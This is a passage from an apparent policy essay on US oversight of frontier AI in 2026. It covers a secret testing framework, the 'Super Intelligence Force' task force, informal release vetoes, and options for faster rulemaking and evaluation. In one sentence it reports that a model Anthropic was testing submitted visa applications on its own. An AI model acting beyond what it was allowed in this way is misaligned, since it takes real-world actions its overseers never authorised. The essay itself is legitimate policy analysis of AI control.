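It makes sense to keep the test itself secret, since a developer could otherwise tune a model to score just below the threshold. That does not explain why the rest of the framework is secret. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October (Conner, 2026,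 *The Many Open Questions*). Conner lists basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether participating developers may still share models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, so a restriction on sharing could weaken one of the few sources of independent results.

How trusted partners are chosen is equally unclear. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* says membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but companies do not know how to qualify. The federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Doing so would take little time and reveal nothing about the benchmark, so there seems to be no security reason not to.

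### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its job is to oversee the White House Accord, which six companies had signed in September. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman, and that this prompted the task force's first "action". *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force had formally adopted its charter by 15 October. The task force also told developers to report such incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super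 Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed on some with the task force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

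The companies would go from signing the accord to hiring auditors in about three months, far faster than any of the bills in Congress could make them. But the commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor who starts in December may also have to wait a month for the standards to check the company against, which the company itself will have written. The hiring deadline will mean more if the companies publish who their auditors are, what those auditors can see and when they will report.

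### Does a release now need federal approval?

No American developer legally needs the government's permission to release a model, but in practice some probably do. Conner calls the present arrangement "de facto" licensing, and Hashim and colleagues imply the same in their comment on the MONITOR Act. A more cautious analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), describes the order as voluntary in form but notes how much machinery it creates for reviewing models.

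The strongest evidence comes from June, before the framework existed. After the licence demand led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with the government approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). OpenAI agreed to give the government a preview (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). It could hardly treat this as an ordinary request, because it had just seen its main rival lose two products overnight.

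This informal approval covers only closed American models with advanced cyber abilities. American open-weight models are exempt, and foreign developers are beyond the government's reach. There is also no public evidence that the government has permanently blocked any model. Still, a developer would be taking a serious commercial risk if it released a closed model that is very good at hacking over the government's objection.

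An informal veto is faster than a licence because officials can use it without writing rules first, but it leaves a company with less protection. An agency that refuses a licence normally has to give reasons that a court can examine, whereas a company that nominally agreed to wait has no refusal to challenge. The order states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer could not use it in court to hold officials to the 30 days. Smaller companies and the public also lose, because they cannot tell whether a delay came from a test result, a political dispute or the developer's own choice.

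### Ways to make rules faster

Governments have several ways to act quickly without relying on informal pressure. Each leaves voters, legislators or courts with less control than they would have over an ordinary law.

| Method | Gain in speed | Cost in accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated standards | A regulator or standards body can change technical details without a new law | Unelected experts, or the industry itself, settle questions that are partly political |
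| Automatic triggers | A response starts when a measurement reaches a set level | Nobody decides whether the response suits the case |
| Emergency powers | An official can stop a model within days | The official acts first and justifies it later, perhaps with secret evidence |
| Review dates | Legislators can pass an imperfect rule sooner because they will revisit it | A useful rule may lapse, and lobbyists get another chance to weaken it |
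| Accredited private evaluators | Several firms can test models at the same time | Testers depend on clients who want a favourable result |

Europe already relies heavily on **delegated standards**, with a long code of practice spelling out a few lines of the AI Act. The SI Force might go much further. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have one, but a federal regulator supervises it and has to approve most of its rules. Without similar supervision, AI companies would again be writing their own frameworks, though jointly. A public body should at least approve each standard, publish it and be able to replace it.

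**Automatic triggers** are if-then commitments written into law. They can keep a rule up to date without a new vote. For example, a law could divide its compute threshold by three every year unless the regulator published a reason not to. If training methods improved more slowly than that, the rule would soon cover many harmless models.

How much accountability is lost depends on whether the trigger is public. Legislators can debate a published trigger before any company has a finished model and billions of dollars in sales at stake, and outsiders can check later whether a model has reached it. The NSA's threshold is classified, so it has neither advantage.

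**Emergency powers** are the fastest of these methods and the easiest to misuse. The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed how a hasty order can harm defenders. A law can limit such mistakes by making each order expire and giving the developer a prompt hearing, as the FRONTIER bill does. The powers are of little use without a duty to report incidents, since officials must first hear about a danger, and of no use once a model's weights are public.

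The right interval between **review dates** depends on the speed of progress. If METR's estimate holds, models would make as much progress in the two years before a review as they used to make in four. Yearly reviews would be better for tests and thresholds, while basic duties such as reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers could last much longer without review. If a rule expires on its review date, opponents can kill it by delaying the vote, so it would be safer to keep the old rule in force until legislators replace it.

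**Accredited private evaluators** save less time than they seem to. METR's work at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people 11 weeks and addressed one main question at one company. Private evaluators are not necessarily faster than government ones, but there can be more of them. Suppose five developers each finish six important models a year, and each model takes one team 30 days to test. Testing all 30 models would take 900 team-days, or about two and a half teams working every day of the year. A government could afford that, even with the extra staff needed to cover holidays and several specialist fields. Speed is therefore a weak reason to let developers hire their own testers while so few companies are at the frontier.

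These methods work best together. Suppose a model crosses a published trigger in its developer's automatic tests, and government evaluators begin work that day. After 30 days they find a serious danger, and an official blocks the release for 45 days while the developer builds safeguards. The government and the developer then have 75 days to test the model and make it safer, without a new law or an improvised request. By comparison, the US government took 118 days in 2026 just to finish the framework.

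### Acting without a Mythos

The government moved quickly on hacking because Anthropic had shown what Mythos Preview could do by using it to find thousands of real flaws, which defenders could then repair. There may be no similarly harmless way to demonstrate the biological risk, because the strongest evidence that a model can help a novice start an epidemic would be an actual epidemic, and ethical researchers can test only safe substitutes.

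For biology, officials are therefore still in Collingridge's early stage, when control is relatively easy but there is little evidence to guide it. Waiting for a biological equivalent of Mythos would be a mistake. Congress could instead decide now what should happen if novices using a model do much better in a laboratory trial with harmless materials, or if an AI tool's virus designs start to succeed more often. The executive order's benchmark covers only hacking, so it doesn't help prepare such a response.
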